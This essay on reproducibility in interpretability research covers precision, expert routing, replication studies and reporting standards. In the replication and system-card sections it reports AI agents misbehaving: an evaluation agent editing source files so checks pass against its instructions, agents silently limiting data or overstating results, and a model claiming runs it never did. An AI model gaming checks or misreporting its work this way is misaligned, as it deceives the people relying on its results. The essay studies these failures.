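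A software default can decide the number format in which a model is loaded. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* introduce the library's first major version in five years, released in January 2026. A release candidate for that version changed the default from FP32 to "auto", which uses the format of the saved model. The same line of code may now load a model in 16 bits.

Rounding matters most when the subject model writes the text that researchers then study, because one changed token affects every token after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment in which models always chose the most likely token, in BF16, on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answers differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. Software that adds numbers in a fixed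 order can remove the variation on one type of GPU, but it makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and results can still differ between GPU types. Researchers can keep these differences from compounding by saving the generated text once and running every analysis on the saved copy.

When two programs give slightly different results, TransformerLens recommends repeating the comparison in 64-bit precision to tell whether the cause is rounding or a bug. Rounding differences should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a bug's effect should stay about the same size.

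Stronger compression changes features. *Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often to fit the model on a smaller machine. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) kept the dictionary fixed and changed only the model's weights, so any change in the features came from the compression. According to the summary in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), most of the features that did not survive were blurred rather than destroyed, and the features' activations in the full-precision model predicted which ones would survive. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, could fail to show the damage at all, so a quantized model that writes as fluently as the original is not a safe substitute for it in a study of features.

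### Experts that change with rounding

*Mixture-of-experts* models are more sensitive to small errors. In each of their layers, a router scores many small networks, called experts, and sends each token only to the highest-scoring ones. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another. This can happen if experts 7 and 8 have nearly equal scores, such as 1.3001 and 1.3000. An error of 0.0002 is enough to swap their order, and the token then passes through different weights.

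Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a model routes the same tokens to different experts when the software changes. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for generating text, and then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different set of experts in at least one layer.

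The two programs also gave the tokens different probabilities. The *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.00154 for this model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts to choose between. When Ma and colleagues made Megatron reuse the experts that SGLang had chosen, this model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing caused most of the difference between the two models.

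The average effect on the output can still be small, because the experts that swap are usually those near the cut-off, which have the least weight among the chosen ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports an error of only about 0.002 in the logits for Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, at half precision. But averages can hide larger changes. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the ordinary one.

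Weight processing can itself cause a swap. Folding is algebraically exact, but it changes the numbers that the computer multiplies and rounds. TransformerLens therefore suggests leaving these models' weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

Ma and colleagues compared routing and probabilities, not dictionary features, so the effect on interpretability findings remains unmeasured. To measure it, a team could adapt their method by recording which experts each token used, running the model in a second program with and without those recorded choices, and counting how many features change in each case.

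## What attempts to replicate published findings have found

Repeating a whole study tests its data, code and conclusions together. Several replications of interpretability papers have confirmed the main result but found that important details changed with the prompts, model or method. AI agents now carry out replications too, and they make their own errors.

### A fact against a false statement

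When a prompt contradicts something a language model has learned, the model can recall the fact or copy the answer in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues studied this in 2024 with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which GPT-2 can complete with "Apple" or "Google". They reported that a few attention heads largely determine the outcome by promoting or suppressing copying. When they multiplied two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

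Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study by Ortu and colleagues on the same two models, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. Many of the original scripts needed substantial changes to work, and the data did not match its description. Ortu and colleagues had said that the models completed every prompt correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts and Pythia for 9,137.

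After Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the data again, the main findings held on both models. But neither the new nor the original results on Pythia support the claim that the words naming the subject carry the factual information.

They then changed the prompts and the model:

| Test | True answers, heads unchanged | True answers, heads changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original prompts | 5% | 46% |
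| GPT-2, "Review" instead of "Redefine" | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-2, second sentence turned into a question | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original prompts | 15% | 22% |

Asking a question worked about as well as changing the attention heads. The 94% figure excludes about 1,400 prompts that GPT-2 completed with neither answer. When those are included, 64% of prompts got a true answer. Dotsinski and colleagues searched again for the most influential heads in Llama, but changing them had little effect. Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or the method may have missed the important ones.

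The result also depended on the topic of the prompt. Changing the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three topics. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contain the answer. The original result was therefore real, but it described a narrow set of prompts better than GPT-2 in general.

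### Circuit tracing by several teams

Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's best-known attribution graphs because the graphs describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. They can only reimplement the method on other models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a library for this in May. In August, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, the group behind Neuronpedia.

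In the joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs for much smaller models, including Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2. Some teams also used a separate transcoder for each layer instead of one that works across layers. The graphs still generally made sense and reproduced many of the original findings. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

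In many graphs, however, error nodes, which hold whatever the features miss, kept the researchers from tracing the important circuits. The graphs also failed to reproduce earlier evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. They instead showed features that worked like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up such geometric structures because their training rewards preserving information but not shape.

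Lindsey and Ameisen helped develop the original method, and teams that use the same library can be affected by the same bugs. The agreement between teams' results is stronger evidence where the teams wrote their own software, as EleutherAI and Goodfire did.

Goodfire also ran a more controlled test, keeping the model and task from a 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien and changing only the method of analysis. That study had found neurons in GPT-2 that promote later years and suppress earlier ones after a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and examined its most influential features for this prompt.

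Some features did promote larger numbers, but the details differed from the 2023 account. The top feature for one answer mostly favoured years above 60, whatever the starting year. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The features may be narrow partly because Goodfire selected them using a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many. Repeating the selection over all starting years would show whether a cleaner circuit emerges.

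Researchers can also replicate their own work before publishing it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) repeated its GPT-2 analysis on DistilGPT2. The main findings held, but an example that relied on almost perfect copying did not, because DistilGPT2 copied correctly only 90% of the time. DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2, so this was a fairly easy test of generality.

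### The same finding in another training run

Most of these replications changed the subject model, which raises the question of what must stay the same for a finding to count as replicated. The same mechanism can appear in different places even in two training runs of one model. Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, like features in a dictionary, so there is no reason to expect head 7 of layer 10 to do the same job in both runs.

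Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in similar layers.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

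Trott treats function as the minimum and the others as useful additional evidence. To try out the scheme, Trott studied heads that attend to the preceding token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. A head's score on a sentence is the average share of its attention that goes from each token after the first to the one before it. A head that always attends only to the preceding token scores 1.

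Such heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. The highest score at each stage of training correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same model and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. The heads' position varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

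Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the experiment does not establish that they have the same function. A stricter criterion would require that, in a second run, the same selection rule finds suitable components and that changing them affects the output in the same way, by an amount within a range the researchers set in advance. Position and timing should count only if the original claim included them. By this standard, the competition between recall and copying carried over to Llama 3.1 8B, but the small group of decisive heads did not.

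### Rerunning a study instead of reading it

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to do it for them. The system uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works through several checks:

1. It compares the conclusions with the recorded results and the code with the research plan.
2. It runs the code and checks that each part computes what the researchers describe.
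3. A fresh session repeats the experiment from the plan and code. It cannot see the report, so it cannot copy the reported numbers.
4. Another agent compares the new results with the reported ones, allowing a difference of 5%.
5. A further agent tests whether the finding holds on a new model or new data, with up to three attempts.

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating known results and half by studying open questions. The other ten were repositories from human researchers.

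More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. This does not mean that 90% of the findings were wrong, because one reproducibility check is whether the code repeats itself, and an output that faces many checks can easily fail one. An output with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would have an 89% chance of failing at least one. Bai and colleagues also ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if the output failed it in any run.

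The most common coherence problem was a lack of error bars or significance tests, which affected 80% of outputs (all 20 from AI agents and four of the ten from people). About 23% of outputs did not fully follow their own plan, and the same share did not justify important choices. Judging from the published averages, only one of the 30 outputs seems to have failed the check that its conclusions match its recorded results.

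Three of the researchers evaluated the same outputs as MechEvalAgent with the same checklists, one person per output, and agreed with it on more than 80% of the checks. Chance alone would produce agreement on roughly two thirds, because most checks pass. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the researchers found, and 51 that they had missed. Some of the 51 are matters of interpretation, since the researchers' judgments about what counts as redundant code often differed from MechEvalAgent's. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the agent could not run the code or could see only the report.

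In one case, an AI agent replicated a study of how GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer", and reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. The human evaluator noticed nothing wrong. MechEvalAgent found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations. The first agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used all the examples.

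Failing to disclose the choice was a fault, but the difference between the two numbers is too small to show much. If each example supplies one data point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a standard error of about 0.13, twice that difference. The result is also not evidence against the original acronym study, because the 0.66 came from the AI agent's replication of it.

### Starting from the claim alone

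Rerunning the acronym code would have given 0.66 every time, because the code contained the limit of 20 examples. A team that designs a new experiment does not inherit such choices, so if it reaches the same conclusion with its own data, controls and code, the finding is unlikely to depend on a quirk of the original set-up.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested whether AI systems can do this. They chose 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics and gave each system only the claim to test, with no access to the paper or its code. The systems were Mechanist, which the researchers had built for interpretability research, Claude Code, and an earlier system called AI Scientist. Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, scored each attempt. The human experts gave Mechanist these scores:

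| What the experts judged | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Mechanist's scores were about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's. The language models also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins.

The scores measure how well each system did the work, not the share of claims that held up. A system that failed to confirm a claim could still score well if it ran a sound experiment and gave a plausible explanation for the different result.

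The weaker attempts show why a failed redesign is hard to interpret. AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing packages and unusual file layouts, and finished with only a minimal experiment. In one steering experiment, Claude Code replaced the required method and used a fixed steering strength, while Mechanist chose the strength by testing several on separate data. A negative result from a badly tuned intervention is weak evidence against the claim. Rerunning the original code can help locate the problem. If the code still gives the published result but a sound new experiment does not, the finding probably depends on something in the original set-up.

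### Why replications fail

The failures have several causes, and only some of them count against the finding:

| Cause | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A repository for removing concepts from models lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks | Nobody can repeat those experiments from the repository alone |
| Broken code | A notebook on how models track characters' beliefs lacked a closing bracket | The notebook needs a repair, but the claim may be correct |
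| Statistical noise | The acronym correlation changed from 0.66 to 0.72 | The circuit may be the same, but the score needs an error bar |
| False claim | An AI agent wrote that its results "strongly supports" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance | The agent's own result contradicts its conclusion |

The negative percentage in the last row means the circuit, on average, scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one in the indirect object task. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published study. Another agent reported finding a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

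The clearest false claims in these studies came from AI agents. The main problem that Dotsinski and colleagues' replication found was that the original claim was too broad, although it was correct for most of the data behind it. Rerunning the code on the same data cannot reveal this kind of error.

### Which papers get replicated, and by whom

None of these studies gives a replication rate for interpretability as a whole, because none took a random sample of papers. Bai and colleagues chose well-known results for their replication tasks and public repositories for their human-written sample. Papers without usable code are harder to include, and they may have more problems. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a replication that fails for unclear reasons. An AI agent replicating a famous result may have learned the answer in training and can aim for it without testing anything.

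Agents that check research also make mistakes. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files so that a check would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and used version control to detect changes. MechEvalAgent also tended to give a pass when a rule was ambiguous, and sometimes reran only part of the code it was supposed to.

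Even a fairly accurate replication agent can make published findings look less reliable than they are. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true, and that an agent confirms 85% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It will fail to confirm 30 claims, 12 of which are true. People should therefore check an agent's negative results before treating them as refutations.

That checking will become more important as replications get easier. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Zach Goldfine that lets anyone ask a coding agent to replicate an interpretability paper on a laptop. The tool first produced a draft replication, on six open models, of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts. Lin and colleagues want the tool's results compared with replications by people, which would give a direct estimate of how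 often the agent is wrong.

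## How to record, report and replicate a finding

Some replications are difficult because nobody recorded a choice that affected the result, such as an AI agent's decision to use only the first 20 acronyms. Researchers have begun to propose what an interpretability paper should report and how stable a result should be before anyone relies on it.

### The standards proposed so far

| Proposal | Applies to | What to report | Pass mark |
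|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Label scores | Corpus, sampling, draws, explainer, stability | ICC of at least 0.5, top-k lift of at least 2 |
| Song and colleagues | Dictionaries | Agreement between training runs | None |
| Méloux and colleagues | Circuits | Overlap between circuits and variation in their errors | Mean overlap above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples |
| Bai and colleagues | Whole studies | Plan, report, code, data, guide to the code | Pass or fail on each check |

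The Minimum Reporting Checklist by van der Ben and colleagues has five fields:

- **Corpus:** its name, size and subject matter.
- **Sampling:** how many examples of the feature firing the researchers used and how they chose them.
- **Draws:** the number of independent draws. Researchers who used only one should say that this is a limitation.
- **Explainer:** the model's name and version.
- **Stability:** the ICC, the top-k lift or both.

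Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for the last field. Researchers vary one choice several times, keep everything else fixed, and calculate the ICC and the lift. The proposal suggests varying the draw by default, because this takes the fewest resources and the draw often causes the most instability. Passing is treated as a minimum condition for comparing papers, not as proof that the scores are valid.

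The checklist is short enough for people to use, but it isn't enough to repeat a score because it has no field for the scorer, the prompts, the dictionary's seed or the software. The check is also hard to pass. In the experiments behind it, no score reached an ICC of 0.5 when the draw or the corpus changed. Those experiments used few passages per label, so a team that uses more has a better chance of passing.

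Song and colleagues want anyone who designs, compares or publishes dictionaries to report PW-MCC, their measure of agreement between runs. They accept that longer training may be a better use of resources in a one-off study of a model, but would still count the missing measurement as a limitation. A claim about a single feature needs that feature's own match in a second run, because a dictionary's average is little guide to any one feature.

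For circuits, Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to justify their settings, disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings, and vary the strength of the intervention. In one test on GPT-2, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most variable at an amplitude of about 0.2, so a circuit found at one noise level may not appear at another.

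The plan in Bai and colleagues' bundle lets a reader check whether the researchers replaced their intended method, without saying so, with one that gave better results. Papers by human researchers rarely come with a plan, so Bai and colleagues extracted one from each finished paper. An extracted plan can't reveal a change made before the paper was written, so a dated plan saved at the start would be better.

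### Where the thresholds come from

Van der Ben and colleagues take their ICC thresholds from a 2016 guideline by Koo and Li in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, and note that a lower ICC can be acceptable in some applications. For the lift, they cite a 2007 paper by Kuncheva on the stability of feature selection. Both sources predate the use of sparse autoencoders on language models.

One way to judge an ICC threshold is to work out how often it lets a ranking go wrong. Suppose that features' true scores and the measurement errors both follow a normal distribution. If a researcher measures two randomly chosen features once each, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is

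$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

| ICC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 10% |

Scores that just pass the check misorder one pair in four, compared with one in two for guessing. Such scores may be good enough for finding features to inspect by hand, but they are weak evidence that one feature is easier to interpret than another.

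The ICC is an estimate. For simulation scores on Pythia, the ICC across explainers was 0.568, which passes the 0.5 threshold, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.362 to 0.728. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be above 0.5. The lift threshold is even weaker, because two top-ten lists from 250 features can pass it with only one shared feature.

Méloux and colleagues call their threshold of 0.8 for overlap between circuits tentative and say the field needs to discuss it. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 89% of their edges, which is a demanding standard. But resampling the prompts leaves the method's settings unchanged, so a circuit can pass and still disappear under another reasonable setting. Very small circuits can also pass easily, so a report should give the circuit's size and error alongside the overlap.

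Nobody appears to have tested whether findings that pass any of these thresholds replicate more often than findings that fail. Until someone does, researchers should publish the stability figure itself and set their own threshold in advance, based on how they plan to use the result.

### A configuration record for one feature

A *configuration record* is a file that lists everything behind a result. Suppose a team claims that feature 1207 in a dictionary for GPT-2 fires on requests for refunds. The feature and all the entries below are invented:

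| Item | Entry | Can someone recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 small, revision 4f1c… | Usually, if old revisions stay online |
| Layer and hook point | Layer 8, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | Often, by testing the dictionary at several points |
| Weight processing | Folded and centred, start token added | Often, by the same kind of test |
| Precision and hardware | FP32, one A100 GPU, batches of 32 | Rarely |
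| Dictionary file | Hash 9b2e…, TopK, 16,384 features | Only if someone kept the file |
| Dictionary training | Seed 3, data order, all settings | No |
| Corpus | The Pile, exact version, 10 million tokens | Only while that version is available |
| Draw | Seed 17 and the number of every passage | No |
| Examples shown | Text and activations of 40 passages | No |
| Explainer | Dated version, temperature 0, full prompt | No, if the provider retires the model |
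| Scorer | Dated version, full prompt, 200 test passages | No, if the provider retires the model |
| Raw outputs | Every reply, including unusable ones | No |
| Software | Revision of the team's code, version of every library | Sometimes, from dates |
| Search | 60 features inspected, one reported | No |

A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same dictionary, even if someone has replaced the file without renaming it. Names are less reliable. For example, Song and colleagues trained on a version of the Pile called "pile-uncopyrighted", so "the Pile" alone doesn't identify the text they used.

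Researchers can recover some missing entries by testing. If the record doesn't mention weight processing, they can run the dictionary on activations from the model with and without that processing and see which it reconstructs better. They can't recover the seed from a trained dictionary, or the replies of a model that no longer runs, in this way.

The passages need to be saved even if the record includes the random seed used to draw them, because the same seed can select different text after the corpus or the sampling code changes. The 240 passages for the refund feature, at 128 tokens each, take up about 120 kilobytes, while the dictionary would take up about 100 megabytes. A team that can't share the text for legal reasons can publish the passage numbers and a hash.

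The last row is easy to forget. If the team looked at 60 features and reported the one with the best score, that score is probably too high, and only the team knows how many others it tried.

### What feature databases record

Neuronpedia covers perhaps half of this record. Its page for feature 29147, in a dictionary for layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, gives the label "new model names and features in automotive contexts". It also gives the dictionary's path, the hook name, the number format, the corpus and the number of passages. It lists the explainer as "gpt-4o-mini", without a date. The page has no seed, file hash or score.

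Two other details would confuse anyone checking the label. The page lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU. If the encoder outputs 0.3 and the feature's threshold is 0.5, the feature fires under ReLU but not under JumpReLU. The page also shows "No Known Activations", although the feature's firing rate of 0.078% implies about 2,450 firings in the 3.1 million tokens listed. The examples may be missing or have failed to load, but either way a reader can't compare them with the label.

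Prompts and scoring methods have their own pages. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* lists the explainer's settings as "Default prompts from the main branch". The main branch is the current version of the code, so the prompts can change after a label is written. A link to a fixed revision would show which prompts were used.

A written description can also differ from what the code does. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, non-firing passages have random tokens marked in the same proportion as firing ones. But when Xupeng Chen rebuilt the marks from the code, non-firing passages had nearly twice as many marks as firing ones. Unless the non-firing passages were also nearly twice as long, the description doesn't match the code that Chen used.

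Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* says each dictionary has a unique identifier made up of the model, layer, description and author, such as GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB. The identifier has no version number, so a corrected dictionary could have the same name as the faulty one.

To guard against later changes, a team that cites a label should download it the same day and publish the file with the paper. Neuronpedia lets anyone download a feature's data as JSON, a structured text format. It also offers complete exports for some dictionaries and takes requests for others (*API and Exports*).

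Software could fill in much of a configuration record automatically. The settings described in SAELens' *Training SAEs* already include the model's name, the hook name and the architecture. Neuronpedia has a validator that identifies errors and missing fields in attribution graph files. A similar tool could reject configuration records that lack a seed or a dated explainer version.

### Conference checklists and system cards

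Bai and colleagues say that top machine learning conferences already have checklist items on statistical significance and the reproducibility of the main results. These items are useful, but an author could satisfy both without naming a hook point or an explainer's version, so interpretability papers need extra fields.

AI companies also use interpretability as evidence in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. All three methods depend on trained tools, so the same questions about seeds and versions apply.

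Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an investigation of transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator read the transcripts and used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state differed from its output. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic concluded that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern.

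In one case, the model had no way to run code but wrote that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The autoencoder's text at that point included the words "never actually ran it". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, but the finding that the model internally represented it as false depends on the autoencoder. So do other findings, such as the model representing a user's approval that the user never gave.

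The card describes the method clearly and says that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. But it doesn't give the layer, the autoencoder's version or seed, the number of transcripts, or how often repeated readings gave the same finding. That frequency matters because such autoencoders can describe the same activation differently each time. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, gives slightly more detail about a sparse autoencoder, which it places about two-thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model.

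Outsiders couldn't rerun these analyses even with a complete record, because the weights are private. Knowing the sample size and the repeat rate would still help them judge the evidence, and publishing those figures would reveal little about the model. Anthropic could also repeat a few of the readings on the final model to check whether the findings apply to the version people use, at least until the next release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed the 5.1 card by only ten weeks.

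In a public correction in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) noted that its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had described a change to the grading of one benchmark that wasn't yet in the published runs. A record written by the software during the run would prevent this kind of mistake, because it lists the settings the program used rather than the ones someone remembers.

### An order for replication

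It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, since a failure there may make the expensive ones unnecessary. Each step should change one thing, and the team should decide beforehand what will count as a failure. For the refund feature, the steps could look like this:

| Step | What a failure suggests | How to reword the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | A missing setting, a bug or uncontrolled randomness | Withdraw it until someone finds the cause |
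| Redraw the examples | The score depended on the choice of passages | "The label scored 0.80 on the first draw and averaged 0.64 over five new ones" |
| Change the scorer | The score depended on one model's abilities | "Scorer A can predict the feature from this label, but scorer B can't" |
| Change the explainer | The examples support more than one description | "One explainer describes the feature as refund requests, the other as complaints" |
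| Retrain the dictionary | The feature depends on the training run | "This dictionary has a feature for refund requests, but two of three retrained ones don't" |
| Change the library | The result depends on how software loads or reads the model | "The feature fires on refund requests when the weights are centred" |

A rerun mostly takes people's time. The human evaluators in Bai and colleagues' study took 2.2 hours on average to assess a piece of research, including reproducing it. Errors in running the code often came from loading models, calculating array shapes and setting up the software. Such errors are reasons to repair the code, but they aren't evidence for or against the claim.

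Redrawing is cheap. At the prices EleutherAI reported in 2024, five draws for 250 features would cost $1 to $7, compared with about $170 for earlier methods.

A lower score on a new draw isn't always a failure. If a team picked a feature because it scored well, some of that score was probably luck, and the expected score on a new draw is

$$\text{average} + \text{ICC} \times (\text{old score} - \text{average})$$

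Suppose that features average 0.60, the refund feature scored 0.80, and the ICC across draws is 0.18. The team should then have predicted a new score of about 0.64. Its mistake was to publish the 0.80 without a second draw. If the score falls further than expected, the team can keep the old label and redraw only the test passages to find out whether the label or the test is at fault.

**Changing the language models.** When two scorers disagree, a person can judge a few dozen of the disputed passages. If a stronger scorer agrees with the person, that is a good reason to keep the label. When two explainers disagree, the feature may be hard to interpret or one of the labels may be bad. Paulo and Belrose point out that scores based on labels don't distinguish these two cases, which is why a test without labels, such as intruder detection, is useful.

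When matching features between the original and retrained dictionaries, the team should compare when the features fire as well as their directions. If a feature has no match, its original label may still be accurate, but the team can no longer say that training reliably finds the feature, and it has even less reason to call the feature one of the model's basic units.

**Changing the library** comes last because it can require rewriting the whole analysis. A quick check is worth doing much earlier, by running ten passages through both libraries and comparing the activations. If the activations differ, there is no point in retraining a dictionary before finding out why.

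A team can replicate a circuit in the same order, using new prompts instead of new passages and a different discovery method instead of a different explainer. If the circuit changes but still works on the new prompts, the team can keep its claim about what the model does and drop the list of exact edges.

### What extra seeds cost

Retraining is the step teams are most likely to skip, especially on large models. The number of seeds they need depends on the claim. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs give a stable average for a whole dictionary. For one feature, checking whether it appears in a single new run can distinguish a feature that returns in at least 95% of runs from one that returns in at most 5%, with at most a 5% chance of error.

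Even if every new run contains a match, it takes 59 runs to show with 95% confidence that a feature reappears in at least 95% of runs, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Few teams can do that many runs, so most should report a count, such as "present in both of two new runs".

Training dictionaries with extra seeds can take little additional compute, because the subject model has to process the text only once. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. Running a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 140 billion operations per token. A dictionary of 131,072 features for activations of 8,192 numbers has about 2.1 billion parameters, so training it adds about 13 billion operations per token. Running the model and training three such dictionaries side by side on the same activations takes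 about 179 billion operations per token, 17% more than with one dictionary.

This saving shrinks for dictionaries with millions of features, where training the dictionary takes most of the computation. The three dictionaries also have to fit in memory together, since storing the activations to train them one at a time would take about 8 terabytes for 500 million tokens. Because all three are trained on the same data in the same order, the comparison tests only the effect of different starting weights.

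Matching can become the bottleneck. One-to-one matching took Song and colleagues a few hours, but with a dictionary 16 times as large it would take about 4,000 times as long, which is more than a year. Nearest-neighbour matching avoids this problem. To check a single feature, a team only has to compare it with every feature in the new dictionary, which takes seconds.

If a team can't afford even one new run, it should say so and limit the claim to the dictionary it studied.
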